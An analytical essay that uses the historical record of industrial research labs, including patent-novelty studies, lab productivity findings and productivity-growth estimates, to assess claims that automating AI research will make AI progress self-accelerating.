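# What the rise of the industrial research lab suggests about automating AI research

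## The industrial research lab, automated AI research, and the argument from one to the other

An industrial research lab is a permanent department of a firm that does research with its own staff and equipment. German dye makers set up the first ones around 1880. By 1940 the United States had more than two thousand, and they did much of the inventing that independent inventors and workshop mechanics used to do.

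Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, in part or in full. Some people in the field expect it to make progress self-reinforcing, since a better system could do better research and so help build a still better one. Few earlier changes in the way people invent have left as full a record as the industrial research lab, which is documented in directories, patents and company archives. That record can't settle what AI will do, but it offers evidence about what happens to technical progress when firms reorganise the work of inventing, a question the AI debate mostly argues in the abstract.

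### What counts as a research lab

The US National Research Council published directories of industrial laboratories from 1920 onwards. To be listed, a firm had to have "separate and permanently established research staff and equipment" (1956 edition, quoted in *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2024). Firms that did research only occasionally, with teams borrowed from the factory, did not qualify. By this definition, the people in a research lab do not also run the plant, and they stay on when a project ends.

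The council had earlier been less strict. In the 1946 edition of *Industrial Research Laboratories of the United States*, Hull still used the 1920 definition, which covers any endeavour to apply scientific facts to the service of mankind. Hull conceded that no sharp line separates research from development and that firms often called plain process improvement "research". A survey published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in 1929 was looser still. According to Irving Fisher's *The Stock Market Crash—and After*, 52% of the 599 manufacturers that replied said they carried on research, and another 7% ran testing laboratories. Many of those firms would presumably have failed the 1956 test, so any count of labs depends heavily on the definition used.

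Factories had laboratories long before they had research laboratories. Homburg (1992), in *The emergence of research laboratories in the dyestuffs industry, 1870–1900*, notes that university-trained chemists worked in industry from the start of the nineteenth century, but as managers, works chemists and analysts, and only rarely in research. He looks for the point at which a firm organized its research work as a hierarchy, with a head and assistants under him. Earlier historians had concluded that research began when dye firms hired academic chemists in the 1860s.

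*Industrial Benefits of Research* (Reese and Wadhams, 1921) describes a case in which a testing room could not do the work of a research department. Charles Reese, chemical director of the explosives maker Du Pont, recalled a large company of the 1890s that had spent several years failing to decide whether to take up a patented process. Its managers had given the question to an analyst who already had hundreds of routine tests to run every day, and his notes on the process were scattered through his ordinary notebook, where they were useless to anyone else. Reese worked the process out in two weeks of undivided attention and turned it down. He organised Du Pont's research department in 1902, and by his account it found in its first year why nitroglycerine was so slow to separate from waste acid, a discovery worth at least a million dollars. That figure deserves some caution, because he was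 speaking to executives whom the National Research Council hoped to win over to research. Even Reese found it hard to separate true research from the control of existing processes, and Du Pont put both under one head.

Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, is the most famous of the period, but it fails the definition for a different reason. It had staff, equipment and a long list of patents, but it belonged to Edison himself. Homburg notes that neither the Edison Electric Light Company nor its successor, General Electric, owned it, and that it had no direct connection with the research laboratory General Electric opened in 1900. Many inventors who ran workshops like this sold their patents and had no intention of manufacturing the inventions themselves.

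That market was large and well organised. *Inventors, Firms, and the Market for Technology* (Lamoreaux and Sokoloff, 1999) describes how firms in the late nineteenth century had long practice in finding, judging and buying other people's inventions, but did not know how to manage inventors on the payroll. Employees resisted contracts that signed their patents over to the employer, and they changed jobs so often that such contracts were hard to enforce.

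The telephone company American Bell was a selective customer in this market. In May 1885 Vail wrote to Edison that the company had examined the patents he had sent and would buy none of them (*Letter from American Bell Telephone Co*). That same year Lockwood, the head of its patent department, advised management against employing inventors at all. He was convinced that it "never will pay commercially, to keep an establishment of professional inventors" (reprinted in Hartog and colleagues). American Bell's successor, AT&T, went on to run Bell Labs, which employed hundreds of researchers with doctorates. Lockwood was wrong, but he had reasons, since a firm that could inspect finished inventions and reject them had little cause to pay salaries for inventions that might never come.

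Firms kept buying inventions after they set up their own labs. An essay on BBVA OpenMind, a publishing site of the Spanish bank BBVA, says the labs of large American firms also looked for outside inventions and advised on which to acquire. Du Pont obtained many of its main innovations this way and then developed them. So labs also helped firms recognise and finish other people's ideas.

### From the dye works to American industry

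Homburg dates the first industrial research labs to between 1877 and 1883, when several of the larger German dye companies created research organisations, after some groundwork by British and French firms. (The earliest use of the term "research laboratory" he knew of is in a Paris trade directory of 1865.) The Berlin dye maker AGFA still had no research lab in late 1878, and professors and lecturers in Bonn and Berlin did its research. By 1891 Bayer had a central laboratory with a scientific library and a seminar room, as well as smaller laboratories for particular applications.

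General Electric followed in 1900 and Du Pont in 1902, but industrial research became common in America later than these well-known examples suggest. Hartog and colleagues, who digitised about 1.6 million patents, found that patents by engineers and teams in large corporate labs were exceedingly rare before 1920 and then multiplied quickly. The First World War had shown American firms how much they depended on German chemicals, and managers had come to think better of science.

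The council's directory listed 297 companies in 1920 and 2,264 laboratories in 1940. In *Selling the Research Idea*, Hintz treats this as nearly eightfold growth and a success for the council, which compiled the directory and also spent those years promoting industrial research through radio talks, magazine articles and laboratory tours. Hull warned that the number of entries was not necessarily a fair measure of growth, partly because mergers folded one lab into another. With each edition, the council also tried to reach laboratories that earlier editions had missed. The growth was still real. By 1946 the labs in the directory reported 133,515 staff, including 54,321 scientists and engineers, and several large companies had not sent in their numbers.

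### How an AI developer makes progress

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers feed the model a huge amount of text, have it predict each next word, and adjust the numbers slightly after every error. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* notes that this simple exercise produces sophisticated capabilities. Developers then train the model further, for instance by giving it tasks in simulated settings and rewarding success.

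A developer can build a better model by using more computing power for training, finding better data, or finding better algorithms, meaning better model designs and training methods. The usual measure of algorithmic progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the computation, the effect is much like doubling the developer's stock of chips.

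Better algorithms mostly come from experiments. A researcher has an idea, an engineer writes the code, and they try it on a small model because a full-size run is too expensive for an untested idea. Most ideas fail, and some that work on a small model fail on a large one. These trials use computing power, known as experimental compute, that could otherwise go to final training runs or serving customers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the labour roughly between research scientists and research engineers. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide who gets how much computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running, and build datasets and training environments.

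AI systems took on the engineering first. Toner and colleagues report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. One participant from an AI company was already using internal tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than he could have built himself. Another, a highly successful researcher, said that on well-chosen tasks models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Neither example measures the gain over a whole research project.

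### The claim that AI progress will feed on itself

The classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

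The first steps are nearly true by definition, but the last is weak. Even if a machine can design a better successor, the successor may be only slightly better, the work may take a long time, and each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If each generation gains half as much as the last, capability levels off even if the chain never ends. Good's argument also covers only design and leaves out the experiments that show whether a design works.

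Today's version of the argument starts from a weaker assumption, that a machine can do an AI researcher's job, not that it surpasses everyone at everything. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved. OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of such work. They take the letter to imply that the companies are close to automating AI research fully. People at AI companies see the work from the inside, which is a reason to take their views on automation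 seriously. Their views are less of a guide to what happens after automation, because nobody has any experience of that.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways the automation of AI research could go. AI might take over a growing share of the research and multiply its speed by 10, then 100, then 1,000, with each gain helping to remove the next obstacle. Or AI might take over the research, but capabilities could level off anyway because each improvement takes too many resources to find. Perhaps some tasks will be hard to automate and will limit the speed of everything else. Or people may keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make, in which case research could go very fast with humans still central to it.

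If some tasks can't be automated, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 90% of the work gives at most a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% gives at most a hundredfold one, however capable the AI is. These gains are large, but they happen only once. The stronger claim that matters here is self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as people or computing power.

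### Inventing a method of invention

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 that the greatest invention of the nineteenth century was the invention of the method of invention. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches gave a concrete example, hybrid corn. He called it the invention of a method of inventing because it was a technique for breeding superior corn for one locality after another, not a single new plant that suited every farm.

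*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the distinction to sort technologies by their effect on productivity. The light bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but the extra growth stopped once everyone had one. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and factories reorganised around it. The compound microscope made research itself more efficient. In this account, an invention like the microscope raises the growth rate for a sustained period because every later discovery takes fewer resources to make.

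Baily and colleagues count better organisation as a possible method of invention, along with better observation, analysis and communication. The industrial research lab qualifies because it brought specialists together, kept their records, and gave them time and apparatus that an analyst with a full day of routine tests could not have had. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI qualifies too, and the case looks easy to make for a system that writes code, reads papers and runs experiments.

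The industrial research lab and automated AI research are both methods of invention, but that does little to support the argument from one to the other. A method of invention might raise growth from 2% a year to 3% and hold it there, which would be an enormous achievement over a century. The AI claim requires growth to keep rising, from 2% to 3% to 5% and beyond. For that to happen, the method has to improve itself fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding the next improvement.

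### The argument from history

The sceptical case from the industrial research lab has six premises.

1. Labs changed what firms invented. They took on problems that needed several kinds of expertise, and their patents more often combined technologies that no earlier patent had put together.
2. Research effort grew enormously, and technical progress did not get faster and faster in response.
3. The results of research fed back only weakly into research. A dye laboratory produced dyes, and a new dye did not make the next one easier to find.
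4. When firms relieved one shortage, another took its place.
5. Diffusion was slow, both for the lab as a form of organisation and for the things that came out of it.
6. Research on AI resembles research in the old labs closely enough for all this to carry over.

If the premises hold, we should expect automated AI research to bring gains, perhaps large ones, and then to be limited by whatever it has not automated.

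The premises differ in how secure they are and how much they bear on the conclusion. The premise that labs changed the content of invention is compatible with almost any view about its speed. The premise about growth is open to dispute, even among people who study the labs. Hartog and colleagues cite work showing that research gets less productive as a field expands, but they also cite a suggestion by Arora and others that labs help to explain why American labour productivity growth accelerated between 1920 and 1970. Both sides would have trouble explaining an acceleration that lasts fifty years and then fades.

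Evidence from outside the labs supports the premise about shortages. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes sixty years in which scientists automated one bottleneck after another, from inference to search to measurement, and each time found that a harder problem remained. That history doesn't rule out that machines could also take over the last bottleneck, as believers in full automation expect.

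Slow diffusion does not greatly weaken the core claim, because an AI developer can use its own new model on the day training ends. Toner and colleagues say that companies often use new models for research before releasing them to the public. A lag like the roughly forty years between the German dye labs and the American surge would postpone AI's effects on farms and hospitals, but the loop could speed up inside a few companies while the rest of the economy barely changed. Diffusion still matters for what those companies have to buy from everyone else, chiefly chips and electricity.

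The rest of the argument depends on the two kinds of research being similar. The industrial research lab is also a single historical case, and it arose alongside mass higher education, giant firms and a world war, so its own effect is hard to isolate even before anyone applies it to AI.

### The opposite reading

The same history supports a quite different conclusion if the only thing the old labs lacked was a way to make more researchers. General Electric's lab could improve a lamp, but it depended on schools and universities to train physicists, and they worked at their own pace. The share of young Americans enrolled in higher education was 3% in 1890, 8% in 1920 and 16% in 1940, according to Hartog and colleagues. Du Pont raised its chemical and mechanical research staff from 212 before the war to 987 at the end of 1918, but only by hiring people trained elsewhere.

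AI would remove that limit. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, argues that once a company has an AI system that can do research at the level of a top human scientist, it can run thousands or millions of copies. Davidson thinks fewer than 100 people may be behind today's biggest advances in AI, so a million copies would make that group at least 10,000 times larger. On this view, the feedback in the third premise was weak only because of what the labs happened to make. When research produces better or cheaper researchers, every result adds to the research effort behind the next, so the slow growth of the past is little evidence of what to expect.

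This reading has a good answer to the claim that research effort rose without runaway growth, because nothing the old labs produced automatically increased research effort. Its argument from the shortages is weaker, because it assumes that the supply of researchers was the binding constraint, the input whose increase would have sped up the work most. If researchers in the old labs were mostly waiting for experiments to finish, pilot plants to work, or someone to choose a better problem, then a thousand more chemists would have spent much of their time waiting too. Davidson's own estimate can also be used against this reading. If fewer than a hundred people account for most of the important advances in a field that employs many thousands, then ordinary research ability is not scarce, and copies will help greatly only if they match the best people in judgement as well as skill.

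An AI researcher and its experiments both need chips, so a company that runs a million copies of one has less computing power left for testing their ideas, unless it buys more or learns to run each copy with less. The old labs didn't have this problem, because a chemist who joined Du Pont in 1915 could think without using any of its nitrating equipment.

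## Whether labs made invention faster or more original

A research lab might give a firm more inventions, more original ones or more valuable ones, and the firm could easily get one of these without the others. A lab could file hundreds of patents that nobody uses, or invent something original that makes another company rich. Firms with labs also tended to be large and to make electrical goods or chemicals, so their patents might have stood out even if they had never hired a researcher. Economists call this selection. The effect of a lab is the difference between what a firm invented with it and what the same firm, with the same products and people, would have invented without it.

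Historians cannot observe how General Electric would have done without its laboratory, so they compare firms, regions and periods. Every such comparison mixes the effect of laboratories with some selection.

### The number of inventions

There is little sign that labs raised the number of patents. In *The Reorganization of Inventive Activity in the United States* (2011), Lamoreaux, Sokoloff and Sutthiphisal randomly sampled more than 8,000 US patents from 1870–71, 1890–91, 1910–11 and 1928–29, then looked up the companies that owned them in financial manuals and the National Research Council's lab directories. Large companies (assets of at least $10 million) with labs received 1.2% of patents in 1910–11 and 16.1% in 1928–29. But over the same period, the share going to companies missing from the financial manuals, most of them probably small, rose from 13.5% to 22.1%. In 1928–29 inventors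 still kept 44% of patents in their own names.

In the Middle Atlantic states (New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania), one of the two main centres of American invention, large firms with labs received 27% of patents in 1928–29. In the other, the East North Central states from Ohio to Wisconsin, they received 15%, and start-ups in which the inventor was an owner or officer were much more common. Yet the two regions patented at similar rates per head. If labs had greatly increased the number of inventions, the Middle Atlantic should have been well ahead.

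The regions differed in other ways, so this comparison isn't decisive. But patent counts probably make the labs look more inventive than they were. Lamoreaux and colleagues note that AT&T patented nearly everything its employees devised, partly for morale and partly because even a minor patent could keep a rival out of a market. A region with many such firms should therefore have had an inflated count.

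Patent counts also show no surge in the decades after the Second World War, when big corporate labs were at their height. The data that Hartog and colleagues analysed contain about 28,000 patents a year by American inventors for 1920–45 and about 29,000 a year for 1946–68. These numbers are rough, because both samples leave out patents with missing details and many inventions never reach the patent office.

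### New combinations of technology

The case that labs made invention more original is better, and rests mostly on work by Hartog and colleagues. They linked their 1.6 million patents to census records to find the occupations of many inventors, and to the lab directories to find which patent owners had a lab.

Hartog and colleagues measure originality using the patent office's filing system, which sorts patents into 474 technology classes, such as wood turning or bearings. Many patents belong to several classes. They count a patent as novel if no earlier patent had exactly the same set. For example, a patent listed under only wood turning and tool driving is novel if no earlier patent listed just those two, even if one listed both together with barrel-making. Outside contractors choose the classes, so inventors can't make their own work look original. When the office changes its system, it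 also reclassifies all the old patents, which keeps the decades comparable.

This measure is crude, as Hartog and colleagues admit. It doesn't count even a brilliant improvement within a single class. Patents also came to list more classes over time, which made new combinations more likely simply because more were possible. That can't fully explain the trends, because the novel share also fell in some periods. One independent check supports the measure. Other researchers have identified breakthrough patents by looking for wording that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and those patents are 84% more likely than others to contain a new combination of classes.

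Between 1856 and 1945, 5.4% of patents were novel in this sense. The share fell gradually in the late nineteenth century, then rose quickly from 1920 to 1950. It rose in every broad field of technology, and most in newer fields such as electronics, communications and chemistry.

To see who was behind the novel patents, Hartog and colleagues took as their baseline a lone inventor who was not an engineer and whose patent did not belong to a firm. They compared other groups with this baseline within the same year. Teams working outside firms did no better than the baseline in any meaningful way. Teams at firms with labs were 3.3 percentage points more likely to patent a new combination, which is about 60% of the overall average. ("Team" sounds grander than it was, since over 90% of team patents had just two inventors.)

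Hartog and colleagues' regression tables only partly support their conclusion that the lab's strength lay in helping teams to invent. When the coefficients are added up, a lone inventor at a firm with a lab was about 2.6 points above the baseline, and working in a team raised this by well under a point. A team at a firm without a lab was about 1.4 points above the baseline. Most of the advantage was therefore associated with being at a firm with a lab, whether or not the inventor worked in a team. The evidence that labs made teamwork more common is stronger. Nearly all the growth in team patents between 1920 and 1945 came from firms, and by the 1940s firms with labs produced over 40% of them.

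Labs also changed who did the inventing. Engineers made up only 0.7% of the American workforce in the 1940s but produced 25% of patents. Some of this could be relabeling, since people reported their own occupations to the census and a mechanic might have started calling himself an engineer. Hartog and colleagues tested this by adding the occupations engineers most often came from, and the pattern held. Engineers' patents were somewhat more novel than the baseline, but about equally so inside and outside labs. The lab therefore seems to have mainly given engineers a place to work, and by 1940 about 40% of their patents came from firms that had one.

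Among inventors born after 1900, those at firms with labs used more recent technologies as they got older, and this pattern was much stronger than among inventors as a whole. But they did not become more likely to combine technologies in new ways. Labs may have helped people keep up with a growing body of knowledge without making them more inventive.

Hartog and colleagues have since published the study in *Research Policy*, and their abstract still describes "an explosion of novelty and teamwork". The 5.4% and 3.3-point figures come from the working paper of April 2024. Two summaries of the published article, *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* by Harvard's Growth Lab (2026) and *Industrial Research Labs Were Invented in Europe* by the Complexity Science Hub, give the same main findings as the working paper. However, the Complexity Science Hub wrongly describes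 engineers as 0.7% of the population instead of 0.7% of the labour force, which would more than double their number. The Hub also claims in its headline that labs made the United States a technological superpower, a much stronger claim than a study of patent classes can support.

### The rise and fall of novelty

Hartog and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that continues to 2000. For the later decades they could not tell which firms had labs, only whether a patent belonged to a firm and whether a team produced it. Adding up their coefficients gives the approximate share of patents with a new combination of classes:

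| Period | Lone inventors outside firms | Teams outside firms | Teams at firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1856–1919 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| 1920–1945 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| 1946–1968 | 7.8% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
| 1976–2000 | 6.4% | 7.2% | 6.1% |

Lone inventors outside firms also became more original. The share of all patents that were novel rose about two points, from about 4.5% before 1920 to about 6.5% in 1920–45. Among lone inventors, who had neither labs nor colleagues, it rose 1.4 points over the same period, roughly two-thirds as much.

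That leaves two possibilities. New technologies such as radio, plastics and electric motors may have given all inventors more things to combine. Or labs may have created many of these technologies and independent inventors then used them, in which case comparing the two groups understates what labs did. Patent classes can't show which explanation is right.

Firms' teams also lost their lead over independent teams. They were 1.7 points ahead in 1920–45, 1.1 points ahead in 1946–68 and 1.1 points behind in 1976–2000. According to Hartog and colleagues, the share of patents with radically new combinations began to fall in the 1950s, while smaller novelties, which they measure with about 150,000 finer subclasses, kept increasing until at least the 1980s. Some of the organisations they call firms were universities or government agencies, but removing those made little difference.

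### How much of the gap is selection

Hartog and colleagues compared different firms with one another. They did not follow the same firm before and after it opened a lab, which would have controlled for many lasting differences between firms. They write that their analysis "sketches trends and correlations and can only hint at causal relations". They also could not separate the labs' effect from the effects of the war, wider higher education and the growth of giant firms.

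Selection by field explains part of the lab teams' advantage, because labs were more common in fields where new combinations were more common anyway. When Hartog and colleagues compared patents within the same broad field as well as the same year, the advantage fell by about a third, from 3.3 points to about 2.1. They used only six broad fields, and a finer division might have reduced the advantage further.

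Lamoreaux and colleagues found another reason to suspect selection. By 1928–29, large firms with labs took 46% of their patents in what were then high-tech industries, such as chemicals and electronics, against 21% for companies missing from the financial manuals. But in 1910–11, when few large firms had labs, the large firms without them took 52% of their patents in those fields, while the large firms with labs took only 19%. The 1910–11 percentages are weak evidence because they come from about 55 and 30 patents respectively, but they suggest that big companies entered advanced industries first and built labs afterwards.

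Labs also recruited from a narrower pool, largely men with technical training. In the 1940s, women's share of inventors at firms with labs was about a seventh of their share of inventors outside firms. Comparing lab patents with other patents therefore partly compares the people who produced them.

A subtler problem is that Hartog and colleagues count any patent that belonged to a firm with a lab as a lab patent, wherever the invention was made. Firms bought many of their patents. In the 1928–29 sample, 37% of the patents held by large firms with labs came from inventors who lived in a different state from any of the firm's labs. Lamoreaux and colleagues also cite the economic historian Tom Nicholas, who studied 69 large firms that ran 94 labs in the 1920s. He found that a quarter of the inventions these firms acquired came from people who lived beyond commuting distance of a lab. He also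 checked General Electric's patents against its employment records and found that about a fifth came from inventors who did not work there.

Nicholas also compared the quality of the two groups' patents and found that those from the distant inventors were substantially more likely to be cited by later patents, which he took as a sign of importance. This weakens the case that labs invented better things than outsiders did, but is consistent with labs being good at judging what outsiders had to sell. When Standard Oil of New Jersey set up its first research department at the end of the First World War, it expected most new ideas to come from outside, and wanted the department to find them, test them and make them practical. A lab that chose well would own original patents without having produced them. This benefits the firm, but it moves inventions from one owner to another more than it adds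 to the total.

Some of the errors count against the labs. Hartog and colleagues could match only 2,504 of the 7,990 labs in the directories to a patent owner. Some of the rest may never have patented anything, but others were probably counted among the firms without labs, which would make the measured gap too small. Hartog and colleagues think that, on balance, they have understated the importance of labs. That may be right about how much work labs did, but it is less convincing for originality, because so many of the best patents seem to have come from outside labs.

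### What the patents were worth

A new combination of technologies may be useless, so value has to be measured separately from originality. Lamoreaux and colleagues checked whether patents granted between 1975 and 2002 cited those in their 1928–29 sample. Lab patents did no better than others on this test. Later patents cited 25% of the patents held by large firms with labs, 32% of those held by companies missing from the financial manuals, and 36% of those that inventors had kept for themselves. Among company patents, the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for firm size, region and industry.

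Citations are a strange test, however, because they came half a century after the inventions. Lee de Forest's patents on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which were very important in their day, received none because transistors had replaced the tubes. This problem is worst in fast-moving fields, which is where labs worked. The researchers therefore also counted the claims that the patent office had allowed in each patent. Large firms had more claims per patent, but having a lab did not raise the number and may have lowered it slightly. When Lamoreaux presented the work at a law school, the audience objected that the number of claims mostly reflects the skill of the patent lawyer.

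These averages also obscure the great inventions people usually have in mind when they praise corporate research. If a lab patented one great invention and ninety-nine trivial ones, its average patent would look poor. The evidence makes it hard to believe that a typical lab patent was especially valuable, but we can learn much less from it about whether labs made more than their share of the very best inventions.

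The two studies disagree less about teamwork than they seem to. Lamoreaux and colleagues found more than one inventor on 14% of patents from large firms with labs and on 10% of those from companies missing from the manuals. They treated this as no real difference because, with 1,124 company patents, it could have been chance. Hartog and colleagues found a gap in the same direction using over a thousand times as many patents. Both results are consistent with labs using teams somewhat more than other firms did, and neither gap is enormous.

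### Why the big labs won

Lamoreaux and colleagues argue that the Great Depression explains why large firms with labs dominated American research by the 1950s, even if small firms were inventing about as well in 1929. The crash ruined many of the local investors and regional stock exchanges that start-ups in Ohio and Michigan depended on. Large firms in the east could raise money in New York or use their own.

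They tested this by looking up companies from the 1929 financial manual in the 1935 edition, counting a company as distressed if it was bankrupt, in reorganisation or missing. Large firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to be distressed than small ones. Firms in the East North Central states were six or seven points more likely to be distressed than similar firms in the Middle Atlantic. Meanwhile the large firms, which had little reason to build factories while demand was so low, put money into research. American companies founded 590 new labs between 1929 and 1936, almost as many as in the boom years from 1919 to 1928, and employment in industrial research grew nearly fivefold between 1927 and 1940.

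The Depression persuasively explains why small firms disappeared, but it doesn't entirely rule out that labs were also a better way to work. Lamoreaux and colleagues found that firms with labs were about 20 percentage points less likely to get into distress, even after allowing for size. Perhaps research helped them survive, or perhaps only healthy firms could afford it. The measure of distress is also biased, because the manual it relies on tended to drop small firms that got into trouble and keep covering large ones. Still, the success of big labs after 1940 is poor evidence that they had been better at inventing all along.

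### Whether labs paid

The most direct evidence against the labs comes from their owners' financial accounts. In *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms’ R&D Productivity*, Knott and Vinokurova (2021) tested the popular idea that lab closures explained a 65% fall in American firms' R&D productivity. Directories from 1975 to 1997 showed no decline in the number of labs. They then estimated a lab's effect on its firm's R&D productivity and found it was small and negative, statistically significant but "of negligible economic impact". They marked the draft as very preliminary.

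*The Impact of Industrial Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*, a version of the study that uses directories from 1921 to 1998, puts the loss at 4.3%. It adds case studies of two firms in each of three industries, one with high research productivity and one with low. In every low-productivity firm, the lab was in some way cut off from the rest of the company.

The productivity measure, RQ, is an elasticity, the percentage by which a firm's revenue rises when it spends 1% more on research and development. Suppose 10% more spending would raise revenue by 1% at a firm without a lab. With a 4.3% penalty, the same firm with a lab would gain about 0.96%. This loss is minor and a tiny part of a 65% decline. It could also be partly due to selection. If firms tended to open labs after running out of easy improvements, their spending would bring in less even without a lab.

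Even so, the result seems to conflict with the idea that labs produce more original inventions. One possible explanation is that the firm behind an original invention is often not the one that profits from it. Hartog and colleagues give the example of AT&T's Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. To keep its telephone monopoly, AT&T agreed with the government in 1956 to license all its existing patents free of charge to American applicants. Other companies built much of the electronics industry on that technology. Similarly, outside companies such as Adobe made money from inventions that Xerox had paid for at its research centre in California. RQ would capture little of this because it counts only the revenue of the firm that funded the research.

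Differences in the periods studied also help explain the differing results. The originality advantage dates from before 1945 and had shrunk by the 1960s. By the last quarter of the century, which Knott and Vinokurova's first draft covers, teams at firms were less original than independent ones. So a lab could have been a good way to organise invention in 1930 but a slightly wasteful one in 1990.

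### The size of the effect

For the labs' best years, the evidence supports a modest gain in originality. Within the same field and year, a team at a firm with a lab was about 2.1 percentage points more likely to produce a new combination than a lone outsider, and about 1.2 points more likely than a team at a firm without a lab. The second difference, roughly one extra novel patent in every eighty, is closer to the lab's own contribution, but it also includes inventions bought from outsiders and the effects of any other differences between firms with and without labs.

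The national effect was smaller still. Large firms with labs held about a sixth of patents in the late 1920s. If all of those patents had the full 3.3-point advantage, they would have raised the national share of novel patents by about half a point. That share actually rose by two points between the period before 1920 and 1920–45. Labs held more patents later, so their contribution probably grew for a while. It could also have been much larger if independent inventors were building on the labs' discoveries, but nobody has measured that.

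The sceptical case about automated AI research starts from the claim that labs changed what firms invented. The claim holds up, though the change was smaller than phrases like "an explosion of novelty" imply. The later history is more relevant to AI. Firms' teams initially led independent inventors in producing original work, but their lead shrank and then reversed, even as companies gained experience and spent more. This suggests that organised research did not keep getting better at producing original work. It doesn't settle whether research was speeding up, because an economy can advance quickly through small improvements, and those continued long after radical combinations peaked.

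## What rising research effort did for productivity growth

Many small improvements never create a new combination of patent classes, but they do raise total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's output grows 4% in a year while its labour and capital together grow 3%, total factor productivity grows about 1%. That 1% includes anything that lets people produce more from the same inputs, such as better machines, roads or management. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance", according to BBVA OpenMind. Total factor productivity is a crude measure of whether American technology advanced faster as firms hired more researchers, but it covers the whole economy and goes back to the nineteenth century.

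### Research staff and spending

American industry's research staff grew from 6,274 people in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to Field's *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (2026). The number of scientists and engineers in industrial labs had already more than doubled between 1921 and 1927, according to Works in Progress' *The rise and fall of the industrial R&D lab* (2020), so it was probably below about 3,100 in 1921. On these figures, research staff grew about ninefold from 1921 to 1940, or roughly 12% a year.

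The economist David Mowery assembled these headcounts for manufacturing, and they are less precise than they look. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field 2003) cites Mowery for a rise of 72.9% between 1929 and 1933. But the rise from 1927 to 1933 was 74%, which would mean that staff barely grew from 1927 to 1929, the last two years of the boom. It would be safer to say that staff grew by about three-quarters between 1927 and 1933, and not to divide that growth between boom and slump.

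The headcounts also exaggerate the growth of total research effort. They leave out independent inventors and factory engineers, who did much of the country's inventing in 1921 but a smaller share in 1940. Some of the new lab staff would otherwise have been inventing elsewhere.

Research spending rose too. Field reports that industry's research and development budget more than doubled in real terms during the 1930s, when industry paid for about two-thirds of American R&D and the federal government for 12–20%. After the Second World War the government became the main funder, paying for more than half from 1953 to 1978. Much of this money went to defence, which BBVA OpenMind puts at nearly half of all American R&D spending in some years of the late 1950s and early 1960s. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find from confidential census records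 that firms' own research spending has risen threefold in real terms since the late 1970s.

### Productivity growth by period

Economists disagree about how fast total factor productivity grew, and especially about the 1930s. The main estimates, in percent a year, are:

| Estimate | Before 1930 | 1929 to the 1940s | After the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 1.97 (1919–29) | 2.27 (1929–41), 1.51 (1941–48) | – |
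| Bakker and colleagues | about 1.1 (1899–1929) | 1.86 (1929–41) | 1.98 (1948–60), 2.21 (1960–73) |

The second row comes from Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*. They give 1.3% for 1899–1941, which implies about 1.1% for the years before 1929. They also report figures by the economist Robert Gordon, who uses different periods: 0.46% for 1890–1920, 1.89% for 1920–70 and 0.64% for 1970–2014.

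Part of the disagreement is about education. Only 11% of Americans aged 14 to 17 were in high school in 1900, against 68% in 1938. Bakker and colleagues treat a better-educated worker as a larger input of labour, which leaves less growth to credit to technology. Field used older data by John Kendrick that mostly left out the rise in schooling. The choice of years also matters. Kendrick had compared 1929 with 1937 and found productivity growth of only 1.6% a year, but 14.3% of the labour force was out of work in 1937, and idle factories make productivity look low. Field instead used 1941, when the economy was closer to full employment and the war had barely affected it. He now puts growth from 1929 to 1941 at almost 3% a year for the private economy outside farming.

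On all of these estimates, productivity growth rose far less than research effort. Research staff more than quadrupled between 1927 and 1940, while growth in Field's 2003 series rose by 0.3 percentage points from the 1920s to 1929–41. In the series by Bakker and colleagues, growth roughly doubled between the start of the century and the 1960s. Gordon's figures show a larger jump, about fourfold after 1920, but its size depends heavily on how he adjusts for labour and capital. His 2000 estimate for 1891–1913, before such adjustments, was already 1.14%.

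Sceptics about AI should concede that productivity growth did speed up in the era of the labs. It then levelled off for decades before falling.

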